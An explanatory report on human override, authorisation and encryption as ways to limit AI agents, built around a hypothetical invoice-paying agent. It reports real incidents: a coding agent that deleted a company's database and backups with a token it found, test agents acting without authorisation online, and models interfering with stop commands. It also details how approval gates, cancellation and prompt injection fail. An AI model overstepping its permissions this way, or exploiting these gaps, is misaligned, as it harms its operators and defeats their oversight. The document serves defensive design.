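# Human override, authorisation and encryption as ways to enforce limits on AI systems

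## What does it mean to enforce a limit on an AI system?

A limit on an AI system is a rule about what the system may do, such as how much money it may spend, which files it may change, who may use it, or when it has to stop. Developers can train a system so that it tends to follow such rules. They or others can also enforce a rule from outside the system, with a switch, a permission check or a lock, which should hold regardless of what the system tends to do. Computer scientists developed much of the vocabulary for this second approach in the 1970s, when they were worried about people with different security clearances sharing one computer. Engineers now apply the same ideas to AI systems that send email, write code and move money.

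An AI model is a program that has learned its behaviour from data. Its weights are the numbers that make up the model, and anyone with a readable copy of them can run it. Running a model to produce output is called inference. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from an international conference on AI safety, distinguishes the model from the AI system, which adds other components such as a user interface or a content filter. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through tools. The model inside an agent only produces output. Ordinary software around it uses some of that output to take actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, so that software is one obvious place to put a limit.

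Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. Suppliers email their bills, and the agent reads them, compares them with the company's orders and instructs the bank to pay. The company caps spending at £10,000 a day. A supervisor in the accounts department can halt the agent, and any payment that would exceed the cap waits for her decision. The model runs on servers rented from a cloud provider, so its weights are stored on machines the company doesn't own. The model might misread a bill. A dishonest supplier might use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in an invoice so that the agent follows it as if it came from its user. A technician at the cloud provider might copy the weights.

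### A tendency and a limit

The company could set the spending cap in two ways. It could write "never spend more than £10,000 a day" into the agent's instructions and rely on the model's training to make it comply. This gives the model a disposition not to overspend. Or the software that passes payments to the bank could add up the day's total and reject any payment that would exceed the cap. This second cap is an enforced limit, because it prevents overspending even if the model's output calls for it. An enforcement mechanism is anything outside the model that makes a limit hold whether or not the model is disposed to respect it.

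A written rule and an enforced limit look the same as long as an AI system follows the rule. In April 2026, PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, had a case where the system did not. Its founder, Jer Crane, was using Cursor, a coding agent that ran on the AI company Anthropic's model Claude. *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026) reports that the agent deleted the company's production database, although its instructions prohibited destructive commands unless the user explicitly asked for one. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent had been doing a routine job in a test environment when a credential (a password, token or key that a system accepts as proof of identity or permission) failed to match. It then found another token in an unrelated file. The deletion took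 nine seconds and also erased the backups. When Crane asked the agent for a reason, its reply quoted the rule against destructive commands, according to ICAEW, an accountancy body. Such a reply is poor evidence of why the model acted, but decent evidence that the rule was in its instructions. The agent was actually limited only by what its credentials allowed, and they allowed it to delete the database.

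Anthropic makes the same distinction in the documentation for Claude Code, its own coding agent. Users can write rules that allow a tool, forbid it or require confirmation first, and the Claude Code program applies those rules, not the model. Written instructions influence what the model attempts but don't change what the program permits. If a user forbids a command, the model can still produce it, but according to Anthropic the program blocks the attempt. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a general design rule that a model's output should count as an input to the decision about permission, never as the decision itself. The paper justifies the rule by the model's unreliability, without needing to assume that the model is hostile.

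Dispositions are still useful because training can carry over to situations nobody foresaw, whereas an outside check covers only what someone thought of and managed to express as a test. For example, it is easy to instruct a system not to pay bills that look wrong, but very hard to write payment software that enforces that rule.

### What a guarantee has to state

Suppose the cap is in the payment software and the company wants to know how far to trust it. A guarantee is a stated property that holds against a stated attacker as long as stated assumptions are true. For the cap, the guarantee might be that payments total at most £10,000 a day, against anyone who can influence the model's output, as long as nobody can alter the payment software and the bank accepts instructions from nowhere else. The list of possible attackers and their assumed abilities is the threat model. Nobody can check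 a claim that the system is "secure" unless it specifies the property, the attacker and the assumptions.

Passwords show why a statement that a limit is enforced should specify the attacker. In their 1975 tutorial *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder calculate that there are 26⁴, or 456,976, possible four-letter passwords. That might be enough against someone who has to type each guess at a terminal, but a computer that tries a million a second gets through them all in under half a second.

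*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, puts the definition of threats before any design work. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (Anderson, 1972) adds that different uses, surroundings and threats lead to different models of a secure system.

Testing cannot replace the statement. The Air Force panel looked at "tiger teams", experts whom an organisation pays to break into its own systems. Every team the panel knew of had got in. A team that gets in has found a flaw, but if it fails, Anderson concludes, the security of the system is unknown, since another team might have succeeded. Saltzer and Schroeder trace the difficulty to the negative form of the requirement, because showing that no unauthorised use can happen means anticipating every possible threat. An invoice agent that stays under its cap through a thousand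 trial attacks might still exceed it under an attack that nobody tried.

Some properties are also beyond the reach of a whole class of mechanism. Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out in 2000 what a mechanism can enforce if all it does is watch a program's steps and halt the program before a violation. The policy has to pass three tests:

- It must judge each run of the program on its own, without reference to other possible runs.
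- If a run has already broken the policy, no later step can repair it.
- Any run that breaks the policy must do so after a finite number of steps.

Policies that pass are called "safety properties", meaning rules of the form "this bad thing never happens". The cap is a safety property. To enforce it, the monitor must store the running total, much as a monitor enforcing Schneider's example of a ban on sending messages after reading a file must record whether a file has been read.

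Now suppose the company wants the agent never to reveal one supplier's prices to another. Whether a message reveals a price depends on what the agent would have written had the price been different. The policy therefore depends on runs that never took place, so it fails the first test. A monitor can enforce only a stricter rule, such as forbidding all messages after the agent has opened the price file, which also blocks harmless messages. The rule "The agent eventually pays every valid invoice" fails as well, because at no moment has it definitely been broken. Adding a thirty-day deadline turns it into a safety property, but a monitor that can only stop actions cannot make a payment happen or keep the deadline from passing. Schneider notes that not every safety property has a mechanism that can enforce it.

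### Halting, permitting, locking

Human override is a person's power to stop, correct or overrule an AI system while it is in use. Song and colleagues distinguish off-switches, which shut a system down, from override protocols, which replace a harmful system or output with a safe one, for instance by leaving the key choices to a person. They say even an off-switch can be complicated, because a system may run on many machines at once, and one that is driving a car has to hand the driving to something else before it shuts down. The invoice agent has a stop button and an approval gate, where an action waits for a person to accept or reject it.

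Authorisation is the narrower matter of whether a particular requester may take a particular action. People often confuse it with authentication, which establishes who or what is making the request. A bank can be certain that a payment instruction came from a company's agent even if nobody at the company wanted the payment. The authorisation check happens at an enforcement point, where the system allows or refuses the request. Surapani and colleagues see an agent's tool call as the natural place for this check, because that is where the model's output first affects the world.

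Encryption limits who can read data or run a model. It scrambles data with a key, a secret string of digits, so that only someone with the right key can unscramble it. A thief who steals encrypted weights cannot use them without the key. The company cannot use them either until they are decrypted for inference, so encryption is often combined with confidential computing, which runs code inside a hardware-protected area that the machine's owner cannot read. Encryption does not limit how a model behaves, so a model with perfectly protected weights can overspend as easily as any other.

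The same mathematics makes digital signatures possible. The signer holds a private key and publishes a matching public one. Anyone with the public key can confirm that the holder of the private key signed a message and that nobody has changed it since. An attestation is a report signed by a device about the hardware and software it is running, or about where a key was made. The company could use an attestation to check what a rented server is running before giving it the key to the weights.

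### What a check has to be like

Anderson's panel was worried about a malicious user who already had legitimate access to the computer and could write programs on it. A modern AI agent is in a similar position, since it starts with valid credentials and can often write code. The panel's answer was the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. The monitor must be tamper-proof, the system must always invoke it, and it must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. The second volume equates this last requirement with being able to prove the monitor correct. All three requirements appear almost word for word in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, the current catalogue from NIST, the US standards agency.

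For the invoice agent, the first requirement fails if the agent can edit the file that contains the cap.

The second requirement, known as complete mediation, is not met if there is another way to reach the bank. Such gaps are easy to leave. Guidance on Claude Code from the University of Vermont explains that the program's permission rules and its operating-system sandbox cover different things: the sandbox confines shell commands and everything they launch, but not the built-in tool for reading files. An administrator who sets up only the sandbox may wrongly believe that a file is out of reach. Saltzer and Schroeder extend the requirement to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and they are wary of software that saves time by reusing an earlier answer. If the supervisor withdraws a permission at noon, a check that reuses its nine o'clock answer will still allow the action.

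Modern systems have the most trouble meeting the third requirement, that the checker be small enough to verify. Anderson applied it to GCOS III, the operating system of a Honeywell computer. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but not while the operating system was working on the user's behalf. If the operating system itself counted as the checker, then the checker was 200,000 to 300,000 instructions long, far too many to verify. A second AI model that vets the first one's actions has the same problem. It can be kept somewhere safe and shown every action, but nobody can test its billions of weights exhaustively. Song and colleagues list research on AI monitors whose errors would have a known bound. Until that work succeeds, a model that vets another may catch many violations but cannot guarantee that a limit holds.

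A checker can also break, and a fail-closed one refuses the action when it malfunctions or gives no answer. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for the related practice of listing what people may do and refusing everything else, rather than listing what they may not do. They reason that a mistake in a list of permissions usually blocks someone, who complains, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions usually lets something through and goes unnoticed in normal use. Claude Code follows a similar rule when it runs unattended, denying any action that needs approval unless the user arranged approval in advance.

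When a check fails closed, the invoices go unpaid. A check that blocks everything never breaks the cap and, in Schneider's terms, violates no safety property, but the company then has a strong motive to switch it off.

### What the mechanisms rest on

Anderson acknowledges that the reference monitor design assumes that something else has identified every user correctly, that guards and locks protect the machines, that nobody can interfere with the communication lines, and that the hardware works. Every enforcement mechanism relies on conditions it does not itself enforce. Its backing is whatever it ultimately depends on for its effect, such as a secret key, a chip, physical custody or a court.

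The payment check depends on the bank refusing any instruction without the right credential, and on whoever administers the computer where the check runs. Encryption lets a company guard a short key instead of a very large file, which is easier. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend relying on keys in general, since a key is easier to protect than the secrecy of a design. But the key has to be stored somewhere, and if it is stored in a chip, the company now depends on the chip's maker. The supervisor's stop button depends on the order reaching rented machines and on the cloud provider acting on it. The provider is bound by a contract that a court can enforce, but a court works much more slowly than an agent that needs nine seconds. In each case, the question is whether the attacker would find it harder to compromise what the limit depends on than to compromise the original target.

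With the backing in view, the three guarantees for the invoice agent look something like this.

| Mechanism | Property | Against whom | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override | After the supervisor orders a stop, the agent starts no new payment | A faulty agent, or one that follows a hidden instruction in an invoice | The supervisor notices in time; the order reaches the payment software |
| Authorisation | Payments stay within £10,000 a day unless the supervisor approves more | The same, and anyone who can send the company an invoice | Every route to the bank passes the check; the agent can neither change the check nor pick up a stronger credential |
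| Encryption | Nobody outside the company can read or copy the weights | The cloud provider's staff, and intruders on its servers | The key stays secret; the chip's protected area holds |

An agent that pays a forged invoice for £9,000 violates none of the three properties. The payment is under the cap, the supervisor has no particular reason to press the button, and the payment does not affect who can read the weights. Preventing it would require a fourth property, perhaps "pay only for goods that have arrived", and a record of deliveries that the agent cannot write to.

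## What does a stop command actually stop?

Suppose the accounts supervisor sees that the invoice agent has paid one supplier three times. She presses stop and expects no new payments to start, but whether that happens depends on which part of the system the button acts on. There are at least six places to halt a running AI system: the agent's process, its pending tool calls, its credentials, its network access, the service that runs the model, and the stored copies of the weights. A stop at any one of them leaves other things running. Even a stop at all six would not reverse the three payments, and she would have to call the bank because it already has those instructions.

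### The agent's process

The process is the running software around the model. Killing it ends the agent's loop at once, so the model receives no further requests from this agent. But a job the agent scheduled for midnight will still run, because the operating system keeps the schedule. Many servers also restart a program automatically when it stops. If the agent saves notes between runs, and the notes include an instruction that a dishonest supplier hid in an invoice, the restarted agent will read the instruction again.

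In July 2026, agents that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing took unauthorised action against real people online. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert. But traces of the agents' work remained on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and some agents had already reused accounts and files that an earlier agent had left there.

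Bad information can also spread to agents that nobody thinks to stop. In *Airlock*, Zhan, Forough and colleagues (2026) built a smart-home service in which a planning agent hands out a schedule once, at startup, and they put a wrong entry in that schedule. An assistant keeps the schedule in memory and operates a desk lamp when users ask. A third agent controls two other devices and doesn't use the schedule. The alarm came 15 seconds after the assistant started work, and without any intervention 13 more faulty lamp commands followed. Blocking the planner's output at that point prevented none of them, because the assistant already had the schedule in memory. Blocking every device command protected the lamp but also halted the third agent, which was working correctly.

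Airlock, the system Zhan and colleagues propose, records which agent has read what. This let it withdraw only the assistant's permission to command the lamp, and the third agent kept working. The assistant also kept giving users wrong answers, which the experimenters had decided to tolerate.

### Calls already under way

The supervisor might instead try to stop the tool calls themselves. Most developers handle these with an agent framework, a library that runs the agent's loop and supplies controls for pausing, cancelling and timing out a run. The documented guarantees for those controls can be weak. Zhan and colleagues found that A2A, a protocol through which agents hand each other tasks, lets an operator cancel one task at a time and guarantees only that cancellation will be attempted.

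Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the controls in six open-source frameworks: LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK, CrewAI, and the Python and JavaScript versions of LangGraph. For each possible failure, Khan wrote the smallest program that could show it. The programs used no AI model because the study tested what a framework does with a given set of calls. A dummy tool logged a line when a real one would have sent an email or taken a payment. Where a framework had no timeout of its own, Khan set a deadline in the surrounding program.

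| Control | What the name and documentation imply | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gate | Nothing sensitive happens until a person decides | In all five frameworks that can ask before an action, another action from the same step went ahead during the wait. CrewAI asks only after the tool has run |
| Rejection | A rejected action does not happen | In the same five, the action could already have happened during the wait |
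| Resuming after approval | Finished work does not run again | Both versions of LangGraph repeated an action that came before the pause. LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's did not |
| Cancellation | Work in progress stops | In all five Python frameworks, a tool running on its own thread took effect after the caller had seen the cancellation. In JavaScript LangGraph, even a tool without its own thread did so |
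| Timeout | Nothing happens after the deadline | Actions landed late in both versions of LangGraph and in Microsoft's framework. LlamaIndex passed. OpenAI's refused to put a time limit on a tool it could not interrupt. CrewAI kept the caller waiting past the deadline, and the action still took effect |

The middle column is Khan's reading of what an operator would reasonably assume, and no vendor promises it as a formal specification. LangGraph does disclose in its documentation that resuming repeats work. Khan found no documented warning that other actions proceed during an approval pause, and leaves it to the frameworks' maintainers to decide which of these behaviours are bugs.

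The approval failure matters most. It happens because a model can request several tool calls in one turn, and the framework may run them in parallel. Suppose the invoice agent asks for a £12,000 payment and, in the same turn, for a change to another supplier's bank details. The payment triggers the approval pause, and the supervisor's screen shows that the run is waiting for her. The change of bank details goes through anyway. Rejecting quickly doesn't help, because the second action finishes before the framework lets anyone respond. In one demonstration with a real web request, the request arrived 512 milliseconds before the rejection.

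Khan also generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval gate. All 577 actions that ran in the same step as the gate took effect during the pause. None of the 363 actions after the gate on its own path did, nor did any of the 331 due in later steps on parallel paths. So if a developer places a sensitive action after the gate on the same path, that action does not run during the pause, as expected.

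### How often live models fall into the gap

Khan tested whether real models trigger the failure by running four of them 100 times on each of three tasks, using an unmodified copy of LangGraph. In 215 of the 1,200 runs, the action that should have waited for a person happened during the pause. GPT-4o accounted for 133 of these, Llama 3.3 70B for 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for 26. A DeepSeek model had none because it never requested the calls together. With GPT-4o, the same failure appeared in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex and 143 of 300 on JavaScript LangGraph.

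The experiment measures how often models bundle calls on three tasks, which Khan chose because they had provoked the failure in earlier trials. The test workflow had the approval on one branch and the sensitive action on another, so every run in which the model bundled its calls was bound to fail. The tools also gave canned replies. The result, 215 in 1,200 or about 18%, is therefore not a rate for everyday use. GPT-4o, which bundled calls most often, dates from 2024.

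In the live runs, the failure occurred when a model requested a harmless lookup alongside a sensitive action. Khan did not find this pattern in recordings of GPT-4o and Claude doing more ordinary tasks from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations for a shop and an airline. None of the 71 batches of calls that included a sensitive action also included a harmless lookup. The models mostly looked things up in parallel and then acted one step at a time. GPT-4o put two or more sensitive actions into the same batch in 9 of its 52 cases, so approving one would not have held back the other. Claude never did this. Khan also collected 13 public reports of stop controls failing, but none describes an action that went ahead while someone was deciding.

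This caution is only a tendency, though, and it disappears when the task changes. Khan gave GPT-4o jobs with two independent consequential steps, such as deploying software and notifying a team, and it requested both at once in all 500 runs. Prompt injection had a similar effect. When Khan hid an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket, GPT-4o bundled the refund with other calls in 95 of 100 runs. Across the four models in that test, all 121 bundled refunds went out during the approval pause. An operator who relies on models acting one step at a time is again relying on a disposition, which a supplier could try to change by hiding instructions in an invoice.

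### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, called SoundGate, moves the decision out of the framework and into a small separate program that each tool must check with before acting. The tool sends an identifier for the run and another for the action. The gate refuses if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released the same action, or if a person has rejected it. If the action needs an approval that nobody has yet given, the gate holds it. Otherwise it releases the action, and only then does the tool send the payment. A thread that survives a cancellation can keep calculating, but the gate will refuse any payment it tries to make.

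With SoundGate in place, no sensitive action got through in the 1,200 live runs. In a small trial of 20 τ-bench conversations, the gate also released all 20 approved changes, adding a delay of about a millisecond to each.

Khan used proof-checking software to verify a mathematical model of the gate's decision rules. In the model, the gate never releases a rejected action, the same action twice, any action from a cancelled run, or a sensitive action before approval. One of the proofs covers any number of runs and actions. Because the model is separate from the program that runs, Khan fed both the same 12 million random operations, and their results always matched. That is very thorough testing, but it isn't a proof about the program. The work also uncovered two bugs, one of which could have released the same action twice.

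All of this assumes complete mediation, meaning that every tool acts only through the gate. If a developer forgets to connect a tool to the gate, that tool can still act during a pause. Khan reduces this risk with operating-system rules that let a tool's process open network connections only to the gate, so a forgotten tool fails with an error. Files and shared memory need further rules, since a tool might write a payment file that another program sends. The design also relies on a working operating system and an honest approver.

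The gate also relies on its records surviving a crash. It keeps them in memory unless the operator turns on a log on disk. Without the log, a restarted gate has no record of which payments it released, so a restarted agent could repeat one. With the log, the gate records each release before the tool acts, so a crash between the two steps leaves a payment that is recorded as released but never reached the bank. The gate would then refuse a retry, which is safer than risking a double payment, but somebody has to notice that the payment is missing. The gate cannot recall a payment request once the bank has received it.

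### Credentials and connections

The supervisor could also withdraw the agent's credentials. The process keeps running and may keep sending instructions, but the bank should reject new ones. How soon it does so depends on whether it reuses earlier permission checks. The supervisor also has to know about every credential the agent can reach. Withdrawing the credential the PocketOS agent was given, for example, would not have stopped it, because it had found another.

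Cutting the network connection stops the agent from using credentials outside its machine, including any its operators don't know about. Processes on the same machine keep running and can still change local files, and queued messages may go out when the connection returns. If parts of the agent run elsewhere, cutting off one machine can also prevent the stop command from reaching them.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, included these measures in interim advice on agents published on 20 August 2026, after several incidents of unsanctioned activity. It plans to replace the advice with formal guidance. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, an organisation should always be able to "pull the plug" and halt an agent's activity immediately once someone detects or reports an incident. The measures listed in Infosecurity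 Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* include restricting the agent's network access and its communication with the model's infrastructure, and using short-lived credentials, which expire even if nobody withdraws them. The advice has no legal force, unlike the stop requirements in the EU's AI Act.

Stopping an AI system "immediately" is a demanding standard. In Zhan and colleagues' tests, a control command to the busiest site took up to 2.3 seconds to work, even with purpose-built machinery. Noticing the problem usually takes far longer. The AISI agents began their unauthorised activity on 25 July, the alert came on 28 July, and staff then needed an hour to shut everything down. Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of the NCSC, said after that and similar incidents that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough". The NCSC also wants organisations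 to make it easy for outsiders to recognise an agent's activity as theirs, which helps because the first person to notice a problem may be an outsider affected by it.

### The model service

The invoice agent's model runs on rented servers, which the cloud provider can switch off. Many other companies buy inference from a model's developer or a hosting firm, which can refuse their requests. In both cases the agent gets no new output, so it can't choose further actions. But its process is still running, and tool calls the model has already requested can still take effect. Some agent software switches to another model when the usual one doesn't respond. The same model may also be available from another provider. Khan, for example, used Llama 3.3 70B through both Together, a hosting company, and OpenRouter, which forwards requests to various hosts.

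A stop at this level also affects more than its target. If a developer withdraws a model from its service because one customer's agent is misbehaving, every other customer's agent that runs on the model stops too, even in the middle of a task.

### Stopping in stages

An abrupt stop can itself do damage. If the kill command arrives after the bank has accepted a payment but before the agent has marked the invoice as paid, the books show an unpaid bill, and whoever takes over may pay it again. Some payments have two phases, in which the bank first reserves the money and later transfers it. Khan points out that if someone approves the reservation and then rejects the transfer, the reservation stands until something undoes it. Other services may also be waiting for the agent, such as a warehouse that releases goods only after payment. The same problem is more dangerous when a system shuts down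 while driving a car.

A staged shutdown does the urgent part first and tidies up afterwards. When the supervisor presses stop, the payment software would immediately refuse new payments but still allow any step needed to complete or cancel one already begun. It would then have perhaps a minute to reconcile the books with the bank's records and hand the remaining invoices to a person. The system would kill the agent's process, withdraw its credentials and close its connections only after that, because withdrawing the bank credential first could leave the software unable to cancel a half-finished transfer.

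If a stop command gives an agent a minute to clean up, that minute needs an enforced end. Unix-like operating systems can stop a program with a termination request, which the program can use to clean up but can also ignore, or with a kill signal, which it cannot ignore. A common practice is to send the request, wait for a fixed period and then send the kill signal. If the agent itself is under suspicion, separate software with its own credential should do the cleanup, because letting the agent do it gives the agent another minute of access.

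Airlock, a tested version of this idea, first holds back everything that the bad data might have reached, waits for each machine to confirm, and then lifts the holds that turn out to be unnecessary. In the main tests, no faulty action got through once the machines had confirmed. When Zhan and colleagues scaled it up to 63 agents, records of the agents' actions reached the central controller more than 30 seconds late, confirmation never came, and only one of 22 runs was free of faulty actions after the alarm. Airlock did at least keep its holds in place instead of reporting success. Its designers also assume that faulty agents won't try to evade the controls, though some models have interfered with a stop in tests.

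A staged stop is the wrong choice when harm is happening quickly and stopping it matters more than a clean shutdown. Anyone watching the PocketOS deletion should have killed the process immediately.

### Copies of the weights

If the company deletes the weights from its rented servers, nobody can start the model from those copies again. A server that has already loaded the weights into memory can keep producing output until someone shuts it down, and backups may survive elsewhere. Still, the company can in principle list these copies and remove each one.

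Nobody can list every copy of a model once its developer has published the weights. Anyone can download the file, copy it, train the model further and run it on their own machines without contacting the developer. The developer can take down the download page and switch off its own service, but neither step affects copies on other people's disks. The developer can't send the file a command either, because it contains only numbers and does nothing until a program loads it. A developer could build a licence check or an off-switch into the program that loads the weights, but anyone with the file can write a different program without it. Encrypting the weights after publication doesn't help, since people already hold them in readable form.

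A court could order people to delete their copies of an open model, but it would have to find them first, and its orders might not be enforceable in the countries where they live. If researchers discover a dangerous ability in the model a month after release, the developer can publish a safer version and ask people to switch, but those who want the dangerous ability will keep the old one.

Some users value open models for this reason. In a press release about research on national dependence on AI suppliers, the University of Surrey treats open models as a fallback for countries whose main supply comes from abroad. It also suggests that the United States might press its allies to restrict Chinese open models. Organisations that obeyed such a restriction would stop using the models, but the files would still work for everyone else.

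## Do people who can override a system do so when it matters?

A stop button and an approval gate both leave the decision to a person. Suppose the invoice agent asks the accounts supervisor to approve a £12,000 payment to an account that a fraudster controls. To prevent the loss, she has to notice that the request deserves attention, understand what the agent did, conclude that it is wrong, have the authority to refuse, and refuse before the money leaves. A failure at any step lets the payment through. If she managed each step nine times in ten, she would stop only about 59% of such payments (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

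The nine-in-ten figure is invented. Researchers have measured the first three steps fairly well, but the evidence on authority and timing consists mostly of case histories.

### Noticing

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of people watching for brief signals, which showed that people detected fewer signals the longer they watched. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews 75 years of attempts to explain this decline, called the vigilance decrement. Many of them use signal detection theory, which divides an observer's performance into sensitivity, how well she can tell a target from anything else, and a criterion, how much evidence she needs before she reports one. Detections can fall because either changes, and the remedy depends on which. A supervisor who is too tired to tell a forged invoice from a real one needs a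 rest, while one who could still tell them apart but has come to assume that every invoice is genuine needs a reason to expect forgeries.

Some critics, including the researcher Hancock, think the vigilance decrement, a decline in people's ability to detect events over time, is a product of laboratory experiments that impose an artificial watch. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* defends its relevance by citing similar declines in surveillance, military monitoring and automated driving, where drivers get worse at detecting critical events over time even in realistic conditions.

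An approval gate helps supervisors notice problems by showing them when to look, but it does so too often.

### Approval fatigue

People who have to answer a long stream of requests tend to stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) reported that users accept 93% of permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. But users rejected 39% of the whole plans that the agent presented for approval.

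A high acceptance rate doesn't prove carelessness, because if 97 requests in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer accepts 97. Finding out whether people are reading requires planting a request that they ought to refuse. Anthropic had a research vendor do this with 1,053 paid professional testers during coding sessions. Partway through, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automated checker, a second AI model that judges each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

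Anthropic was arguing for that checker, which it made the default the same month. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than an engineer protecting her own database, so 13.6% is probably too low for her. The decline during the session is harder to dismiss, since the stakes were equally low at the start and the end. But it may be partly because people who click quickly are more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt.

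Fatigue also leads people to turn off permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

Suppose an agent makes 400 requests a day, 1 in 500 is harmful, and the reviewer catches 70% of the harmful ones. That is 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8 harmful requests a day. The reviewer misses 30% of them, or 0.24 a day, so one harmful action gets through about every four days. The table keeps the rate of 0.8 harmful requests a day and varies the share the reviewer catches.

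| Share of harmful requests caught | Harmful actions let through per day | One gets through about every |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (testers after 50 prompts) | 0.76 | 1.3 days |
| 13.6% (all testers) | 0.69 | 1.4 days |
| 70% (the assumed reviewer) | 0.24 | 4 days |
| 89% (Anthropic's automated checker) | 0.09 | 11 days |

To let through only one a year, the reviewer would have to catch about 99.7%. With 400 requests in an eight-hour day, she has 72 seconds for each if she takes no breaks and does no other work.

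The calculation assumes that harmful requests are accidental, but a fraudster may be able to keep sending invoices until one is approved. If a reviewer catches 70% of fraudulent invoices, at least one of five gets through 83% of the time, unless an early refusal prompts someone to investigate.

### Understanding what the agent did

Reviewers can fail even when they take several minutes over each decision. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills a coding agent and six small programming tasks. The agent wrote correct code in two of the tasks. In two others it made an error that caused the automatic checks to fail, with a comment pointing to the problem. In the remaining two, the code had a silent defect, which passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements. The researchers had told participants that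 the checks covered only basic functionality.

Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers fixed 57%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. An organisation choosing overseers should therefore look for people who know the work, and give little weight to how confident they are.

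Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't. Some of the difference is probably time spent fixing the defect after finding it. On the successful tasks, they also spent a larger share of the time not typing, which is consistent with reading and thinking. A manager who judged overseers by visible activity might pick the wrong ones.

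A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps not for long. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with failed checks, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

Better displays don't necessarily make people more accurate at checking an AI agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three user studies of people doing this. People given a detailed log of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. The researchers then built an interface that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

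### Agreeing with the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output and discount evidence against it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a strict way to measure it, by counting the cases in which someone first gives the right answer, then switches to the machine's wrong one after seeing it. This separates bias from ordinary mistakes.

One of the largest effects comes from a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. They showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with a suggested rating for each, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. No real system produced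 the suggestions, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to advice they believe comes from an AI, not how often a working product would mislead them.

Training doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in using AI, worked through six invented cases. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. The researchers planted serious errors in the advice given to one group. According to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, that group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning and the group with error-free advice scored 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Since both groups had advice, the gap combines the harm from bad advice with the benefit from good advice.

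Other studies find much less automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts doing tasks that fit their work. Five of the nine used online crowd workers, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Another three used experts on realistic tasks and found much weaker effects. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports an experiment in which a fluent explanation attached to wrong AI advice cut lay people's accuracy by about 21%. Practising physicians' accuracy held steady, and medical students were in between.

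The accounts supervisor is more like the physicians than the crowd workers, because she knows the suppliers and will have to explain any loss. But the effort of checking could still make her less likely to override the system. In an experiment with 2,784 people, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, participants corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when a correction took extra work. An approval screen creates the same condition if it accepts a payment with one click but requires a written reason for a refusal.

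### When the system argues its case

An agent's request often comes with a justification written by the same model. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how persuasive AI-written text can be. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations with either an AI system or a human. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Elite competitive debaters, who had researched the issues and could earn bonuses, moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did. The AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. An AI system raised donations by about 21p, compared with 7p for professional canvassers.

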